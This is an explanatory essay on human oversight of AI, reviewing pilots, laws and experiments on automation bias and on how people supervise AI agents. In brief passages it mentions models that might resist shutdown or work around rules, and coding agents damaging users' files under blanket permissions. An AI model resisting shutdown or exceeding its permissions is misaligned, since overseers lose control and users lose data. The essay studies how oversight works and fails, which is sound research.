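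Utah is testing a gradual reduction in human involvement. A pilot that began on 5 October lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

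The physician therefore starts in the loop and ends up over it. This is sensible if the early cases show that the AI is safe, but a few hundred cases can only reveal fairly common mistakes. If 1 prescription in 100 were wrong, the chance of finding no mistake among the first 100 would be

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the AI made a serious mistake for 1 patient in 100, a physician who approved its output for 100 patients would have a 37 percent chance of never encountering a mistake. After 500 patients, that chance would fall below 1 percent. If the AI instead made a serious mistake for 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake.

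The European Union's TechDispatch gives two further reasons for caution about sampling. Reviewers find a mistake only after it has had its effect, and people outside the sample may never learn that something went wrong. It is reasonable to accept those limits for acne creams, because most mistakes will be minor and patients can see whether their skin is getting worse. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for drugs with rare but dangerous side effects.

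### Microsoft's rules for the model

Most of these rules place duties on organisations and their staff, but Microsoft has drafted rules for the AI's own behaviour. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), an article in THE Journal, describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that the company published in September. The code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

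Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A code like this could help the caseworker with her last ability, stopping the system, because a stop button works better on software that doesn't resist it. It wouldn't help her notice when to press the button. The code is also voluntary, and in practice "human control" will usually mean control by Microsoft's customers, so a more obedient system gives claimants no more say.

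### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that many oversight requirements do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what they require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes or correcting its bias. He also argued that because the policies are written as if people can do this, governments find it easier to adopt flawed or controversial software. For example, an agency criticised for its fraud detector can answer that a human checks every case.

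The Michigan fraud system shows why the effect of human review is hard to judge. Its reviewers may have prevented many false accusations, but nearly half of the allegations were wrong even when reviewers took part. An agency would have been wrong to cite their involvement as proof that the system was safe.

Someone also has to take the blame when the checking fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

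One of the cases Elish studied is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Pilot error is an incomplete explanation, because the automation had suddenly returned control to the pilots in a situation for which they had too little training.

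In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure that drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver had neglected the job, but a person who is at fault can still be a moral crumple zone if the blame stops with them when it should also reach others.

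A defender of oversight could reply that Green's evidence comes mostly from overseers who lacked the conditions they needed. The European Union's TechDispatch lists four such conditions, taken from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 deal mainly with the first three. The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, failed on the fourth. Staff could in theory reject a notice, but management used targets to reward them for the number they issued, and many notices went out without proper review. A law that requires training and override buttons can still leave such targets in place.

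As a remedy, Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it. The European Union's TechDispatch also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and recommends that organisations reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

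Airport security already uses a method that could supply some of the evidence. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and tells screeners whether they caught each one. A benefits agency could similarly mix 50 refusals it knows are wrong into a caseworker's files. If she corrected 20, her catch rate would be 40 percent. Suppose the agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and 5 percent are wrong. Even if she reviewed them all and did as well as in the test, 3,000 wrong decisions would go through, and the public could decide whether to accept that.

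Such a test could overstate how well the overseer catches mistakes, because she may be more alert when she knows that someone has planted them, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It would still be better evidence than a policy saying that a human reviews each case. Johann Laux, who co-wrote the definition of "in the loop" used here, has proposed going further by designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail or have the wrong motives. He recommends rotating overseers, having several people decide together, and letting those affected go to court.

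Green's argument is strongest against an agency that uses the promise of oversight to justify a system it couldn't otherwise defend. It is a weaker reason to remove overseers from systems already running, because without them there may be nobody who can stop an obvious mistake.

### Which humans?

An overseer, however capable, usually works for the organisation that benefits from the system. The European Union's TechDispatch describes a large experiment for the European Commission in which hiring and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The people affected by such decisions would have different priorities, but under Article 26 they mostly just receive information. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them.

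The European Union's TechDispatch suggests giving affected people ways to report errors and appeal, and telling them what changed as a result. This would help overseers find problems that nobody inside the organisation can see. But affected people would be giving feedback only after someone else had decided what the system is for.

Participatory design brings people in earlier. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together to give workers influence over the computers employers were introducing. *Heritage: Having a Say* (Kensing and Greenbaum, 2012) describes its guiding principles. Designers should even out differences in power and use democratic methods, so that people with little say in the organisation have a say in the design. They should study the work where it happens, learn from the workers and teach them what the technology can do. They also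 need tools, such as mock-ups, that let people without technical training try out ideas, and they should look for alternatives to the technology management has in mind.

Sasha Costanza-Chock extends this to communities in *Design Justice* (2020), which argues that design should centre those it directly affects, especially people that designers usually ignore. One reason is that they may know things designers don't. A claimant with three part-time jobs knows how her income varies from week to week, which a designer with a salary may never think to ask about. Another reason is fairness, since the claimant will go without money if the software gets her income wrong. Fairness is a reason to include her even if the designers have already thought of everything she would tell them.

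The people most exposed to harm can be the hardest to include. A claimant with three jobs has little time for workshops, and those who attend may not represent the rest. Claimants may also disagree with others who have a legitimate interest, such as taxpayers who want the agency to catch fraud. These are reasons to pay participants and invite several groups rather than leave the design to the software company and the agency.

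Organisations can also involve people to make a project look legitimate without giving them power over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues found a similar problem, drawing on published projects and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects consulted people about limited parts of a system and rarely let them decide what it should do or whether to build it.

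Participation can change a system when participants control part of it. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they would allocate donations, and the algorithm treated the models' choices as votes. It distributed food more fairly than the charity had. This is good evidence that affected groups can shape how an algorithm makes choices, though the charity had invited them and had little to lose by agreeing.

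People may ask for something other than a predictive system if they can question the whole project, not just details such as the layout of a risk score. In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people who had been through the American child welfare system or worked in it. Many worried that software for predicting risk to children would make existing problems worse. They proposed using data to support families, and also suggested solutions with little or no technology.

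Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) report in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* that the city developed software to pick out welfare applications for investigation and took unusual care to remove bias. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed the project, but it went ahead with a pilot anyway. The software turned out to be biased in new ways and no better than caseworkers, and the city dropped it. The recipients got the result they wanted, but apparently because of the pilot's findings rather than their objection. If the software had performed well, they would have had no power to stop it.

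## Do people still decide when an AI advises them?

People who get advice from an AI usually do better than people working alone, but they also accept many of its mistakes, including some they would have avoided without it. An official who signs every decision may therefore have made very few of them herself. A law such as the AI Act can require that she has the authority to overrule the software, but researchers have to measure whether she uses her own judgement.

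### How can anyone tell who decided?

A caseworker reviews 100 benefit claims. For each one, software has already suggested whether to pay or refuse. The software is right in 90 cases, and the caseworker would be right in 80 if she worked alone.

If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right in 72 cases (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong in 2 (0.1 × 0.2). They would agree in all 74 of these cases, because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same.

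In fact she approves 98 of the suggestions. She and the software might agree in more than 74 cases because the same claims are hard for both. But even if she would have made all ten of the software's mistakes on her own, she would also have made ten others, so they would have agreed in at most 90 cases. To approve 98, she must have deferred to the software over her own answer at least eight times.

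Suppose both of her overrides are right. She has corrected two of the software's ten mistakes, so her catch rate is 20 percent. The final accuracy is 92 percent, which is better than the software or the caseworker alone, and her agency could present it as proof that oversight works. Other reviewers could have handled the same claims quite differently:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Mistakes caught | Right answers spoiled | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
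|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Approves 98 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 92% |
| Approves 88 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 70% | 92% |
| Ignores the software | 26 | 8 | 18 | 80% | 80% |

The second and third reviewers were equally accurate, although one of them hardly took part. The fourth made every decision herself and got the worst results. All four had the same override button. So neither accuracy nor the power to override shows that a person decided.

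A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't show whether a caseworker is still deciding for herself. She may accept its suggestions out of habit, or she may have rechecked a claim because the software's suggestion differed from her view, found a payslip she had missed, and changed her mind. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what she thought before she saw the suggestion and what she does when the suggestion is wrong.

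Both require questions with known right answers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on diagnosis, fraud and similar tasks. Nobody could calculate a catch rate for the label "antisocial behaviour" in the car park case, because people disagree about what would count as a mistake.

### Are people and AI better together?

Researchers call it augmentation when a person working with an AI performs better than the person would alone, and synergy when the pair also performs better than the AI would alone.

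The largest review so far found the first but not the second. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. An effect size is one measured difference between two conditions, and one paper can supply several. They converted all the effect sizes to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples.

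On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.53). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of that size would raise an average score of 70 to 75.3. But the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (synergy, *g* = −0.35). If the better of the two averaged 80 on the same test, the pair would average 76.5. The synergy figure is based on only 171 effect sizes because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

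AI agents searched for papers for this review, screened 15,495 records, read the full texts and extracted the numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Another agent, built on a different family of models, checked a larger random sample and mostly agreed with the original agents, though different models can make the same mistakes.

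An earlier review, which people carried out by hand, found the same overall pattern, and this is one reason to believe it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), by the same team, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. The two reviews share almost no studies. The newer figures look slightly worse, but the margins of error overlap and the reviews used different criteria for including studies, so this isn't good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

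Augmentation is a poor measure of whether people decide, because someone who copied every answer from a better AI would show a great deal of it. Synergy is more informative, since the same person would score exactly zero. Negative synergy means that people used their own judgement in some cases and lost accuracy by doing so.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review discusses two tasks from one set of experiments in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people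 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Across the review, pairs gained when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46) and lost when the AI was (*g* = −0.54).

Physicians can also get little benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't measure why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

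In the 2026 review, pairs of people and AIs did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the benefits office, the software could add up the payslips while the caseworker judged whether a claimant had a good reason for leaving a job. The caseworker would then still be making a decision, even if she never overrode the software's total. The review can't show that dividing the work caused the better results, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate subtasks in advance.

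The experiments may also have understated how well people can do with AI advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Similarly, a caseworker who never hears which refusals a tribunal later reversed can't learn where the software tends to fail.

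Synergy tended to be positive (*g* = 0.30) when participants got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's reasoning, but it was clearly negative (−0.31) when they got explanations without feedback. The positive figure is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero, and no study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Still, it makes sense that people can't use an explanation well until they have seen it go wrong a few times.

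### When a reliable AI starts to fail

Average results across many tasks don't show what a reviewer would do if a good system malfunctioned. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 physicians and an AI that classified heart sounds.

Each physician judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, then edited its suggestions so that they were correct for nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

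Half the physicians saw the AI's suggestion before they heard the recording (the AI-first group). The other half listened, gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer (the AI-second group). The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, the use of interface rules that make people think for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help physicians catch the AI's mistakes.

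| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.45% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians unaided |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.33% (AI-first 64.58%, AI-second 52.08%) |

In the first block, physicians overruled a good system when it was right, which lowered accuracy. In the later blocks, they corrected some of the system's mistakes, so they weren't simply copying it, but they would have done better without it.

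In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, so the physicians were right only when they rejected its suggestion. They did so in 58 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. The AI-second group, which was supposed to be better protected, did little better than chance.

Those physicians could still hear a murmur. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's suggestion, were about as accurate at the end as at the start. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians, having read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, took each disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse themselves. Answering first may have made this more painful, because they then saw every disagreement.

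Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the figure rose to 37.5 percent.

The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students. The AI failed over about half an hour of work, in the same order for everyone, whereas a real system might fail slowly or only for certain patients. Each block had ten recordings, so the final gap between the two groups was little more than one recording per person. The experiment is decent evidence that answering first didn't help here, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

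Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists showed a similar weakness. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

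That comparison combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so it overstates the harm. Real screening systems also make far fewer mistakes. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also covers, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Screening programmes can therefore benefit overall even if radiologists are poor at catching the AI's errors, as long as those errors are rare.

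Experience seems to help people keep using their own judgment when an AI advises them, though more in some settings than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans in which an AI had marked some harmless features as suspected aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

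The problem also occurs with human advisers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Unlike a human expert, one faulty AI system can give the same bad advice in every hospital that bought it.

### Does it help to answer first?

The heart-sound result was a surprise because cognitive forcing had worked before. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 percent of the time and otherwise suggested replacing a different one.

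Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing them. The researchers counted all three requirements as cognitive forcing and found no significant differences between them. Another group had no AI.

| Condition | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient over all questions |
|---|---|---|
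| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of cases people got right, but they still did much worse on those cases than people who had never seen the AI. Forcing barely changed total accuracy, so participants probably also rejected slightly more good advice. An organisation that measured only total accuracy would have concluded that forcing was useless.

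As in the heart-sound experiment, people with a failing AI did worse than people without one, even when they had to think before seeing its advice. The two experiments differ on whether making people think first was better than showing the advice immediately, and there are at least three plausible reasons for this difference.

The first is how easily people could check the advice. The meal AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. A physician who heard a murmur and then read "normal" could only replay the recording. The second is the AI's reputation. The physicians had read that their AI was 96 percent accurate and then worked through a block in which it was nearly that accurate, while the meal AI made mistakes at a steady rate. The third is the comparison group. People who saw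 the meal suggestion at once also saw a persuasive explanation for it, so forcing may have had more harm to undo.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but other results favour the first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting whether psychiatric patients would become violent, a forecast nobody can check on the spot. Three forcing methods all failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. They failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people forcing is meant for.

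Whether people saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own answer also mattered little when the AI was good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, not a significant difference. With ordinary reference tools, clinicians scored 75 percent. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

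Answering first also leaves a record. Everett and colleagues found that, among clinicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's opinion and fell in 12. In the benefits office, the same procedure would show how often the caseworker abandons her own answer and whether she tends to abandon the right ones. But answering first doesn't guarantee two independent opinions. The clinicians pasted their answers into the chat, and the transcripts suggested that the model's "independent" analysis sometimes drew on those answers.

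### People who disagree with an AI can still pass on its bias

The hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a problem other than people agreeing too much with the AI.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

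About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The instructions warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always taking its advice. Judging by how often they agreed with the AI, they were making up their own minds.

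The generic AI, which was discriminatory, still changed the outcome. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. The group with the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices in total, so a nudge that changes only a few choices per person can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction.

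The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices, as strongly with an AI as without one. So if a company replaced its biased software with fair software, its staff would still override it in biased ways. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review the overrides as well as the AI, and give staff guidance, which participants had asked for, on when to overrule it. EU Policy Lab's summary for policymakers, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for checking the whole system instead of relying on individual overseers.

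The choices were artificial. Professionals saw a short table of characteristics and never met an applicant. Several said in interviews that they were good at judging people case by case, but the experiment can't show how well they do that. But much screening of job applications consists of reading short summaries quickly, and the experiment was fairly close to that.

### How often do officials overrule an AI?

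Outside the laboratory, people follow AI advice at very different rates. Spanish police accept VioGén's domestic violence scores about 95 percent of the time, while judges in New York City reject most release recommendations for people charged with violent felonies.

The Spanish figure has drawn attention because some of the women were later killed. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that a judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the system had rated 55 of them as being at negligible or low risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) adds that about 85 percent of women in active cases had a low rating. If the scores contained no information, roughly 83 of the 98 women would be expected to have had low ratings. The scores therefore seem to have had some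 value, but they still missed more than half of the women who died.

It is unclear whether officers could have known better in those 55 cases. Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist quoted in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, says researchers don't know how officers use the tool, because nobody has done the studies. Spain's interior ministry has seldom given academics access to the data.

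American judges who decide whether to release people before trial are far more willing to disagree with an algorithm's advice. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in one US city. Judges there overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of recommendations to detain one.

These judges were plainly deciding, but about 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm would have. The researchers calculated how many defendants would have missed court or committed an offence if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They had the algorithm release defendants at the same overall rate as each judge, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm.

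One reason is that irrelevant events affected the weaker judges. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them next. The better judges didn't react this way.

In New York City, the official assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80 percent of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that judges followed this advice about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. The Data Collaborative for Justice, the research centre behind the study, found in *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* that judges gave extra weight to previous convictions and unstable housing, in effect counting them twice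 because the assessment had already included both. Some of these factors correlate with race, which helps explain why Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to face bail or detention despite a recommendation to release them.

Judges also differ in how often they follow an algorithm's release recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that 15 percent of the judges it studied followed them less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent. Which judge hears a case could therefore matter more to the defendant than what the algorithm recommends.

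Even judges with full discretion respond to how advice is presented. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes how Kentucky judges began to receive bail recommendations along with the risk predictions they were already getting. Their decisions changed, although the predictions did not. A rule that turns a score into "release" or "detain" contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so whoever writes that rule takes part in every decision.

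### When do people override well?

In the study by Angelova and colleagues, about one judge in ten beat the algorithm. These judges were similar to the others in politics and years of experience. In a survey, they put more weight on things the algorithm didn't use, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and less on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to attach conditions such as treatment or counselling to a release.

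A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusually clear test of whether officials can spot a wrong score. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk calls are labeled "mandatory" to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one. For over a year, some of the scores were wrong because the system read certain records as zero.

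*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66 percent of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. They also investigated about 30 percent of calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct score was lowest. Overall, their decisions matched the correct scores, which they never saw, better than the faulty scores they were shown.

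The workers were still far from catching every error. More than half of the calls with a mistaken label led to an investigation, though some of these families may have needed one for reasons the score didn't cover. But the workers did much better than the heart-sound experiment would suggest, even though they had to go to a supervisor to do so. Unlike the physicians, they had a second source of information, because they had heard or read what the caller said about the child and could look up the family's records themselves.

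In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report an even more encouraging result from a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. They didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

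Children in families with an available score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more families or concentrating on those with high scores. Their notes suggest that with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and so spent more of the discussion on recent changes. A child with a long record but a stable home might not need another visit, while a child with a shorter record and a new adult in the house might.

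Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the law didn't allow a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself, so they had to simulate one. If they are right, this is a case of synergy in a real agency whose decisions have serious consequences.

The people who successfully overrode the software all had information it lacked and enough freedom to act on it. A caseworker who sees only the form that the software has already processed is in a much worse position. Before asking her to be more vigilant, her agency could let her call the claimant.

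## Can people oversee AI agents at work?

People can oversee AI agents at work, but asking them to approve every action works badly when there are many requests. In an experiment for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. Experienced users often switch approvals off and step in when something looks wrong, but it is much less clear how many mistakes they catch that way.

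### Why are agents harder to check than advice?

The caseworker who reviews 100 claims gets one finished suggestion for each. Suppose her agency gives her an AI agent as well. She asks it to track down a claimant's missing payslips, and it searches her files, emails an employer, corrects the record and drafts a letter. It stops several times to ask whether it may continue.

She is now the agent's user as well as its overseer. She wants the payslips, so every request delays her own work. To judge a request properly, she has to remember what the agent has already done, understand what it will do next and think about what could go wrong. She can't save all her checking for the end, because the letter may read well even if the agent emailed the wrong employer about the claimant's benefits.

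People overseeing agents also have a lot to check. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Expert users are best able to judge the agent's work, but they also had more of it to check, with an average of 12 actions and 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

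The following sums are an illustration, not a measurement. A worker gives an agent 60 instructions in a day, has to approve a third of its actions, and can spare two hours for checking:

60 × 10 = 600 actions

600 ÷ 3 = 200 approval requests

120 minutes ÷ 200 = 36 seconds per request

60 × 2,400 = 144,000 words of output

Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take ten hours. The worker has 36 seconds for each request only if they read nothing else, and running a second agent at the same time would cut that to 18 seconds.

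People don't need to read every word of an approval request, since most actions are harmless, but the requests often don't help them tell which ones are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had blanket permission to act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because all 290 reports describe something going wrong, they can't show how often approvals prevent harm.

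### How do software developers oversee agents?

Software developers were the first to use agents heavily. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight.

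| Stage | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Set limits, such as things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked |
| Planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail it needed |
| While it ran | Glanced at its log and occasionally stopped it | Its stated reasons could be wrong, and redirecting it often failed |
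| Afterwards | Read the code and ran tests | They hadn't written the code, and had to review it again after every fix |

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked for its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly. Much of the oversight happened before the agent did anything, so a law or policy that only requires someone to review outputs would not cover it.

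Developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's finished work. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and code for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

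Checking an agent's plan is a risky substitute for checking its work. The caseworker might approve a plan that includes "contact the employer", and the agent could then send the employer the claimant's whole file. Tests are better evidence, but they only cover what someone thought to test. Another developer felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, but agents with similar training can make the same mistake, as the council's three agents might.

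Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these shortcuts as laziness. Nobody can read everything, and a developer who studies the plan may prevent more trouble than one who watches a log. But interviews can't measure how many errors people missed because of each shortcut. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers all described the smaller jobs that people gave agents in mid-2025, and skipping real-time monitoring is riskier when an agent works alone for hours.

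### What happens to approvals over time?

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users (a turn is the work that follows one instruction).

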